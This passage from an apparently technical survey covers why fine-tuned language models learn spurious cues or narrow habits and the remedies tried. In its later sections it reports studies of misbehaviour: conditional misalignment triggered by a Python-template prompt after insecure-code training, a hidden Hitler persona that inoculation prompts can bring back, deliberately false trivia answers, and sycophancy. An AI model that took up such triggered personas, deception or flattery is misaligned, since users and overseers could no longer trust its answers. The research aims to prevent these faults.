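Grammar can be a cue, as can vocabulary and formatting. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) tests whether models associate sentence structures with subject areas. It represents a sentence's structure as a sequence of parts of speech, so "Where is Paris located?" becomes adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. A sequence that occurs often in the data is called a syntactic template.

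Shaib and colleagues took facts from Wikipedia that link two names, such as Paris and France, and wrote a deliberately neutral template for each type of fact. In the template for facts about countries, one name "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the other. The template for facts about genres has much the same meaning but a different sentence structure. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 of these sentences. They then tested the models on completing facts written in either the template for that type of fact or the template for another type.

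The table shows the accuracy of the OLMo 2 versions that had already been trained to follow instructions, first with the matching template and then with a template from another type of fact.

| Wording of the test sentence | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% / 42% | 92% / 51% | 94% / 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% / 40% | 91% / 43% | 93% / 42% |
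| Antonyms | 90% / 41% | 90% / 49% | 93% / 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 24% / 25% | 22% / 27% | 13% / 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 53% / 44% | 75% / 63% | 84% / 50% |

With the original wording, switching templates lowered performance by 41 to 54 percentage points, and larger models did no better. The drops were similar in versions of OLMo 2 without instruction training.

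However, some of these errors are reasonable answers. The neutral sentences don't specify which relation they express, so only the template indicates it in training. When a sentence about Catalonia used the template for what kind of thing something is, the model answered "province" instead of "Spain". The experiment clearly shows that models can use structure to decide what type of answer to give. It is weaker evidence that structure overrides meaning, because the neutral sentences contained little meaning that could conflict with the structure.

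Shaib and colleagues base that stronger claim mainly on the antonyms, which hardly affected accuracy with the matching template. But in one antonym version, a name is perceived "to lack a superficial detachment" from another, a double negative that still implies a connection. The random words also count against the claim, because they kept the parts of speech and accuracy with the matching template still fell to 24% or less. The models seem to have relied on both structure and plausible phrasing, not on the sequence of parts of speech alone.

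They then tested finished models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection in Tülu 3's data that builds its prompts from fixed templates. They couldn't tell which template a model had seen with each input, so they treated a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and as unfamiliar if it didn't. After they replaced words in the templates with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy at classifying short messages as positive or negative was 85% with familiar templates and 48% with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o-mini scored 100% and 44%, GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% with both.

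This method would produce a gap even if the training templates had no influence, because a model that gives a right or wrong answer with one wording will usually do the same with a near copy of it. Some of the groups also seem to have been tiny, since Llama 4 Maverick's scores with familiar templates (33%, 50%, 67% and 83%) are all multiples of one sixth. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm whether the GPT-4o and Llama models trained on FlanV2, and they did not test reasoning models. In a case study, they report that templates from other tasks could change how often a model refused harmful requests. Comparing a model trained on FlanV2 with one that wasn't, as Murray and colleagues did with Qwen2, would better test whether the data is responsible.

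### Cases in later models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar fault in newer models, which began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word *goblin* became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. Much of the increase in GPT-5.4 came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

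The cause was a reinforcement learning reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward gave higher scores to answers containing *goblin* or *gremlin* than to answers to the same problem without those words. Creature words had thus become a cue for playfulness, a case of feature ambiguity in the reward.

The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI also found many creature words in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. Developers often reuse a model's answers as training examples for later models, so a habit can pass from one model to the next. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool.

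Anthropic traced a different fault in early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this with a tool that turns a model's activations into a written description. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model answered, and before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when they replaced *vodka* with *champagne*.

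Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some SFT examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data. These answers are in the wrong language, and training on them also rewards sensitivity to weak cues, because a model can predict a Russian answer to an English prompt only by picking up slight signs that the user's first language is Russian. Finding the examples supports this explanation, but only retraining without them would show how much of the behaviour they caused.

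A model can respond inappropriately to a cue even when its fine-tuning data has no examples of that response. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines prompts with a hint that points to one answer option without giving real evidence for it. Most of the pretrained models in the experiments already followed such hints in plain text. Fine-tuning on a small set of general assistant conversations, none of which contained a hint, could make a model follow hints in the chat format too. Just putting eight ordinary exchanges in the prompt had part of the same effect. In such a case, the fine-tuning data has no hint-following examples for a tool like TURF to find, so a developer can't fix the behaviour by deleting them.

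## Remedies for each fault

To fix a fine-tuned model, a developer first needs to know which fault in the data caused the problem. A reversed-cue test can reveal feature ambiguity, and a test that changes something that stayed constant in the training data can reveal distributional narrowness, though a model can fail both tests.

### Diagnosing a refund model

In an invented example, an online shop fine-tunes a model on 2,000 refund requests and the correct replies. The model should approve a refund if the customer asks within the return period given in the prompt. In the training data, 95% of the requests are either valid with an order number or invalid without one. Every prompt gives a return period of 30 days, and every request is an email.

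The developer could proceed as follows:

1. List the properties that predict the decision but shouldn't affect it, such as the order number. Separately, list everything that never changes, such as the return period and the email format.
2. For each suspected cue, write requests in which it points to the wrong decision. Include both valid requests without an order number and invalid requests with one, because a model that approves everything would get all the valid ones right.
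3. For each constant, write requests that change it. Put an order number in half of the valid requests and half of the invalid ones, so that the cue doesn't predict the decision.
4. Run the original model on the same tests. If it does badly too, the test may just be hard.

The results might look like this:

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out requests | 80% | 96% |
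| Order number always misleading | 80% | 30% |
| Order number unrelated to the decision | 80% | 65% |
| Same, with a 14-day return period | 78% | 50% |
| Same, with chat messages instead of emails | 80% | 64% |

The 30% result shows that the model relies on order numbers. The 65% in the row above is the best comparison for the 14-day test, since order numbers are uninformative in both. The further drop to 50% suggests that the model also ignores the return period in the prompt. The email format seems to have done no harm.

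The two failures need separate fixes. Suppose half of the requests in the 14-day test come within 14 days and the rest come between 15 and 30 days. A model that no longer used order numbers but always applied a 30-day limit would approve them all and still score 50%.

### Edited and reweighted examples

The most direct remedy for ambiguity is to add counterexamples, which a developer can make by editing either the cue or the intended feature in existing data, leaving the other unchanged. For example, a developer can remove the cue by deleting the order number from a valid request and keeping the approval. A developer can also change the intended feature by moving the purchase date from 12 days ago to 45, keeping the order number and changing the reply to a refusal.

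Editing the cue is easy to automate, but the developer has to know what the cue is. Editing the intended feature also works against cues nobody has noticed, because those cues stay the same while the right answer changes. It takes more work, since someone must write the new answer, and the people making the edits can introduce new cues, as SNLI's crowd workers did when they wrote contradictions with *not*.

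In the 2026 experiments that ranked 37 features of text, the effect of counterexamples depended on their number, not their share of the data. This is consistent with the linear model, where progress depends on the share multiplied by the number of training steps. With a fixed number of passes over the data, a larger dataset means more steps, so the product depends only on the number of counterexamples.

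The experimenters also trained Qwen3-1.7B on three of the four combinations of two features. For example, they could add English code to Spanish code and English prose, then test the model on Spanish prose. The model followed the intended feature on the missing combination in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the cue was more than about 12.7 nats stronger than the intended feature. These failures occurred mostly when the intended feature was a behaviour such as lying. Three combinations still leave some ambiguity, because "code" and "code or anything in Spanish" both fit them.

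Reweighting makes existing counterexamples count more in training. It usually requires a label for the cue on every training example. Just Train Twice, a 2021 method, avoids the need for these labels by training a first model, treating its errors on the training data as likely counterexamples, and giving them more weight in a second run.

Singh fine-tuned a model on data with a cue in 99% of the examples, then gave each example it got wrong five times the usual weight when fine-tuning a second model. With the capitals cue, the first Llama model got only 7 of 10,000 training examples wrong, although about 100 lacked the cue. Those 7 counted as much as 35 ordinary examples, too few to make a difference. Accuracy without the cue was 67.9%, compared with 69.6% after ordinary fine-tuning.

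Singh did better with a penalty that discourages the model from representing the cue and the intended feature along similar directions. The penalty requires a small balanced set of examples with labels for the cue. It didn't help with speaker labels, which were hardly aligned with sentiment to begin with. For both models, it raised accuracy by exactly 10.0 points on the capitals cue and on the shared-words cue in MultiNLI. Four identical gains would be an unlikely coincidence, so the size of the effect needs checking.

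### Naming the intended feature

A developer can also state in the training prompt which feature matters. In the refund case, the developer could tell the model to decide only by the return period.

The experimenters tested such instructions on each feature of their 663 pairs. Compared with a neutral prompt, naming a feature moved the fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B towards it in the large majority of cases, including most cases where the feature had been losing. Naming some of the strongest features moved the model away from them, perhaps because they had little room to gain. In Qwen3.6-27B, naming also worked for harder features such as lying. The named feature didn't always win, even when the model shifted towards it.

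The linear model suggests why this could work. If the instruction makes the model use the intended feature before fine-tuning begins, the remaining error is small, and relying on the cue can do little to reduce it. Naming the feature requires neither counterexamples nor knowledge of the cue, and it takes almost no effort to try. However, naming barely affected linear probes, so a developer who trains a probe instead of fine-tuning the model needs another remedy.

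### Removing the cue inside the model

Concept ablation blocks a cue in the model's activations. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Some components correspond to recognisable concepts. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, removed the components for unwanted concepts during fine-tuning.

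In the two-weight model, this is like setting the cue $s$ to 0. The cue's weight then has no effect on the error, so training can reduce the error only through the intended feature. This would work even with a perfect cue, as long as the chosen components contain all of the cue and none of the intended feature.

On a task with a spurious link to gender, the method eliminated the model's reliance on gender. It also succeeded in 12 of 16 versions of a task where the model had to learn to answer the intended multiple-choice question and ignore a second one. The developer doesn't need counterexamples, but has to recognise the unwanted concept among the components.

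Sun and Troitskii instead trim the model's weights after fine-tuning. For each weight matrix, they subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and write the difference as a sum:

$$\Delta W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\dots,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$$

Each term is the product of a column of numbers, $u_i$, and a row, $v_i^{\top}$, scaled by $\sigma_i$. This is the singular value decomposition. They keep only the largest terms and add their sum back to the original weights, with no further training.

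The tests covered three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and four datasets with naturally occurring cues, such as shared words. Keeping 5% to 20% of the update's terms reduced the accuracy gap between examples that fit the cue and examples that don't by 23% to 68%, while accuracy fell by less than 2 points. Keeping the smallest terms or a random selection worked less well, so the benefit doesn't come only from simplifying the update.

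A developer can trim without knowing the cue, but needs to know it to choose how much to trim. The reported reductions use the best setting for each model and dataset, and Sun and Troitskii could identify that setting only by measuring the gap.

It is also unclear why a shortcut would be in the smallest terms, since a strong cue causes the largest weight changes in the linear model. When every negative film review had a marker, trimming raised accuracy from about 51% to 87%, but only by undoing nearly all of the fine-tuning. Some of the improvement on natural cues may likewise come from moving the model back towards its original weights.

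### Averaging over edited inputs

Someone who can't retrain a model can still reduce its reliance on a known cue. Matton and colleagues published a method in October 2026 that edits each input to have every possible value of the cue, runs the model on each version and averages the predictions:

$$f(x)=\sum_s w_s(x)\,M(x_s).$$

Here, $x_s$ is the input $x$ with the cue changed to $s$, $M(x_s)$ is the model's probability for the label, and the weights $w_s(x)$ add up to 1.

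In one example, a biography's content makes the person 80% likely to be an attorney. In training, 95% of attorneys had one gender and 95% of paralegals the other. The model gives a probability of attorney of about 98.7% if the text has the gender common among attorneys, and 17.4% if it has the other. The simple average of the two is 58%, whichever gender the original text had. This is correctly above 50%, but lower than the 80% that the content supports.

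Better weights would reflect how often each gender went with such content in training. The gender common among attorneys would get a weight of $0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.05=0.77$ and the other 0.23, which gives

$$0.77\times0.987+0.23\times0.174\approx0.80.$$

Matton and colleagues estimate these weights from the probability the model gives to each edited text. The estimate can be poor if the model was fine-tuned only to predict the label, so they run checks on unlabelled test data and use the simple average if a check fails.

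The table shows the average scores for six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on the reversed-cue tests. As before, the score is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Task and training | No averaging | Averaging | Fine-tuning on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, all tokens | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Mathematics, label only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
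| Occupation, all tokens | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation, label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

Averaging removed most of the damage and sometimes matched balanced data. It also helped models that had not been fine-tuned, raising the mathematics score from 0.113 to 0.609. The method requires editing the cue and running the model once for each of the cue's values. A simple program could replace the user's opinion in the mathematics task, but the gender edits required Claude Opus.

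The theory assumes that each value of the cue occurs with both labels in training, so it does not cover a cue that perfectly predicts the label. The edits must also leave the relevant content intact. The method suits classification better than generating written replies because it averages the probability of a label.

### Widening the data

To fix narrowness, the developer needs to add the cases missing from the data. The shop could train with several return periods, products and message formats, and with harder requests, such as an order that arrived in two deliveries. Varying the instructions let Lin and colleagues' models follow new instructions again, and adding true invention claims to Tülu 3's data made models reject fewer such claims.

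The additions can create new cues. If all the chat messages were about shoes and all the emails about coats, the model couldn't tell whether format or product mattered. Choosing each property at random avoids this. With four return periods, four products and four formats, 2,000 examples would include about 500 emails and about 125 emails about coats, and likewise for every other value and pair.

Varying one property of the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will succeed when a different property changes, as Lin and colleagues' results with card values above 10 showed. Adding worked reasoning to the answers helped there, but it didn't change the difficulty of the training problems, so it doesn't show how much a wider range of difficulty would help.

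### Mixing in general data

When a developer can't list everything the data leaves out, mixing in general examples may preserve the model's existing behaviour, and it can also help with the target task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained 150-million-parameter models on mathematics, code or instructions, with or without general web text mixed in. Fine-tuning without the web text would have needed up to 1.87 times as much target data to match the best mixtures, though only 1.09 times as much for code.

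Mixing general data into fine-tuning raised the accuracy of 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models by up to 4.5% on web navigation and by 2% on questions in Basque. However, if a share $\rho$ of the steps uses general data, training takes $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many steps, or twice as many when half the data is general. These tests measured performance on the target task, which mixing need not harm, but they don't show that mixing corrects behaviour elsewhere.

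Mixing can also turn narrowness into ambiguity. Suppose a model learns a harmful behaviour from coding prompts and ordinary behaviour from general ones. In the earlier two-weight model of spread, the general prompts force the weight on the general tendency to zero, so the coding feature alone must produce the harmful behaviour. The model then behaves normally unless a prompt looks like code.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern when insecure code was mixed with helpful conversations. When insecure code made up as much as 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25.0% when a system prompt asked it to answer in a Python template. With 20% insecure code, the rate with the template was still 22.3%.

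Mixing didn't confine the effect of the bad medical advice that Soligo and colleagues used as training data in this way, perhaps because medical questions are harder for a model to separate from other requests for advice than code is from conversation.

With insecure code, training on good data afterwards worked better than mixing it in. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers about 0.4% of the time with the template and almost never without it. A developer who uses either remedy should therefore also test prompts that resemble the narrow data.

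### Staying close to the original model

A proximity penalty adds a cost for moving away from the original model. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested the loss

$$L=L_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda D_{\text{KL}},$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty was effective against emergent misalignment, but the model did poorly on an artificial arithmetic task that required it to behave very differently from before.

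This drawback makes sense because Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the fine-tuning examples, where the developer wants the model to change. Soligo and colleagues computed theirs on other subjects, which leaves the model freer to learn the intended task. Such a penalty requires prompts from outside the narrow data, but the original model can supply the reference answers.

Kaczér and colleagues also compared ways of choosing general examples to mix in. Randomly chosen examples didn't hinder learning, but gave only moderate protection and led to more incoherent answers. The best overall method scored each example by

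$$\frac{L_{\text{misaligned}}-L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}}+\varepsilon},$$

where the two losses measure how badly misaligned models and an aligned model predict the answer, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. If the losses are 1.2 and 0.8, the score is about 0.5. High-scoring examples are those that misaligned models find especially hard to predict. The method also removed refusals, because these dominated the selection and made the model's answers less coherent. It requires models that are already misaligned, though they need not have trained on the same narrow data.

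A lower learning rate also keeps the model closer to its starting point, but slows training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that reaching the same error at a tenth of the learning rate takes about ten times as many steps. With general data mixed in, the model could train at a high rate without the usual loss of earlier skills.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, then leaves the request out when the model is used. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capitals. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals.

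Tan and colleagues suggest that the request makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change. Suppose the model would answer in Spanish with probability 0.01 under an ordinary prompt and 0.95 when told to. The SFT push towards Spanish is 1 minus this probability, so it falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The push towards capitals remains strong because the prompt doesn't mention them.

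Inoculation prompting has helped with both faults. On three narrow datasets, the training prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a reduction from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models.

To address ambiguity, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Llama 3 8B on restaurant reviews that had high ratings if they mentioned ambiance and low ratings if they didn't. The training prompt told the model to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance. When the test data reversed this pattern, the best such prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the cue.

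Prompts that described the cue vaguely worked less well than specific ones. In another task, telling the model to "respond" rather than "behave" as if the user's solution were right made the prompt much less effective against sycophancy. Prompts that more strongly elicited the unwanted behaviour before training usually worked better, so a developer can screen prompts without training on each one. The correlation was 0.90 for the ambiance cue and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other comparisons.

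Suppressing a behaviour doesn't necessarily teach the right one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim. Kaczér and colleagues found that inoculation protected a 7-billion-parameter model less well than a 32-billion-parameter one, and that eliciting an evil trait during reinforcement learning could prevent the model from learning the task at all.

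### How much of inoculation is conditionalization

Riché and Warncke (*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, 2026) object that part of inoculation's effect is conditionalization, since a model can tie its behaviour to any fixed training prompt. In a few of their experiments, unrelated sentences, such as one stating that honey never spoils, produced a significant share of the effect that inoculation prompts did. The inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one.

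Varying the wording usually restored at least some of the wanted trait, but often the unwanted one too. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* also identifies a different problem, which is that the model learns little of anything if the prompt asks for exactly what the training answers contain, because it can already produce them.

Conditionalization can't be the whole explanation. In the ambiance experiment, prompts that named an unrelated property, such as shoe size, worked much less well than the correct description. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt that resembled an effective one but left out the description of the fault didn't prevent misalignment.

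Still, the suppressed behaviour can return. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against a hidden Hitler persona by telling it in training to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When later asked their name without that instruction, the inoculated models almost never called themselves Hitler, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without inoculation. When the instruction was included, the inoculated models did so nearly every time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes brought the persona back. Another inoculation prompt left fewer such triggers, so the effect depends on the wording.

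In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained to give false answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt present, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Training on the model's own answers therefore reduced the misalignment but didn't remove it.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a prompt is more likely to bring back the unwanted behaviour if it produces activations close to those from the inoculated training prompts. Similarity in activations predicts this better than similarity in wording, although the evidence is only correlational. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests leaving the inoculation prompt off examples that don't show the unwanted behaviour. In one comparison, these examples made up 5%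 of the data and had either a single ordinary prompt or a variety of ordinary prompts. The effects varied across six setups.

### Which remedies suit which fault

The table shows the fault addressed in the experiments above and whether the developer must know the cue in advance.

| Remedy | Fault | Must the developer know the cue? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | Ambiguity | Yes, unless the edits change only the intended feature |
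| Reweighting groups | Ambiguity | Yes |
| Reweighting training errors | Ambiguity | No |
| Naming the intended feature | Ambiguity | No |
| Concept ablation | Ambiguity | Yes, or recognise it among the model's components |
| Trimming the update | Ambiguity | Only to choose how much to trim |
| Averaging over edited inputs | Ambiguity | Yes |
| Wider or general data | Narrowness | No, but must know what is missing to widen the data deliberately |
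| Proximity penalty | Narrowness | No |
| Inoculation prompting | Both | Yes, or the unwanted behaviour |

Tie training also addresses ambiguity, even when the developer doesn't know the cue. Group reweighting has been tested on both faults in image classifiers. GroupDRO, one version of it, beat ordinary training on correlation shift but did worse on diversity shift.

Much of the evidence on ambiguity comes from small language models. Results exist for Singh's penalty only on models of about 1 billion parameters, for training on three combinations only on Qwen3-1.7B, and for trimming only on models of up to 7 billion parameters. These results still need to be repeated on large models. Inoculation against emergent misalignment has worked in GPT-4.1, but its reversed-cue test used an 8-billion-parameter model.
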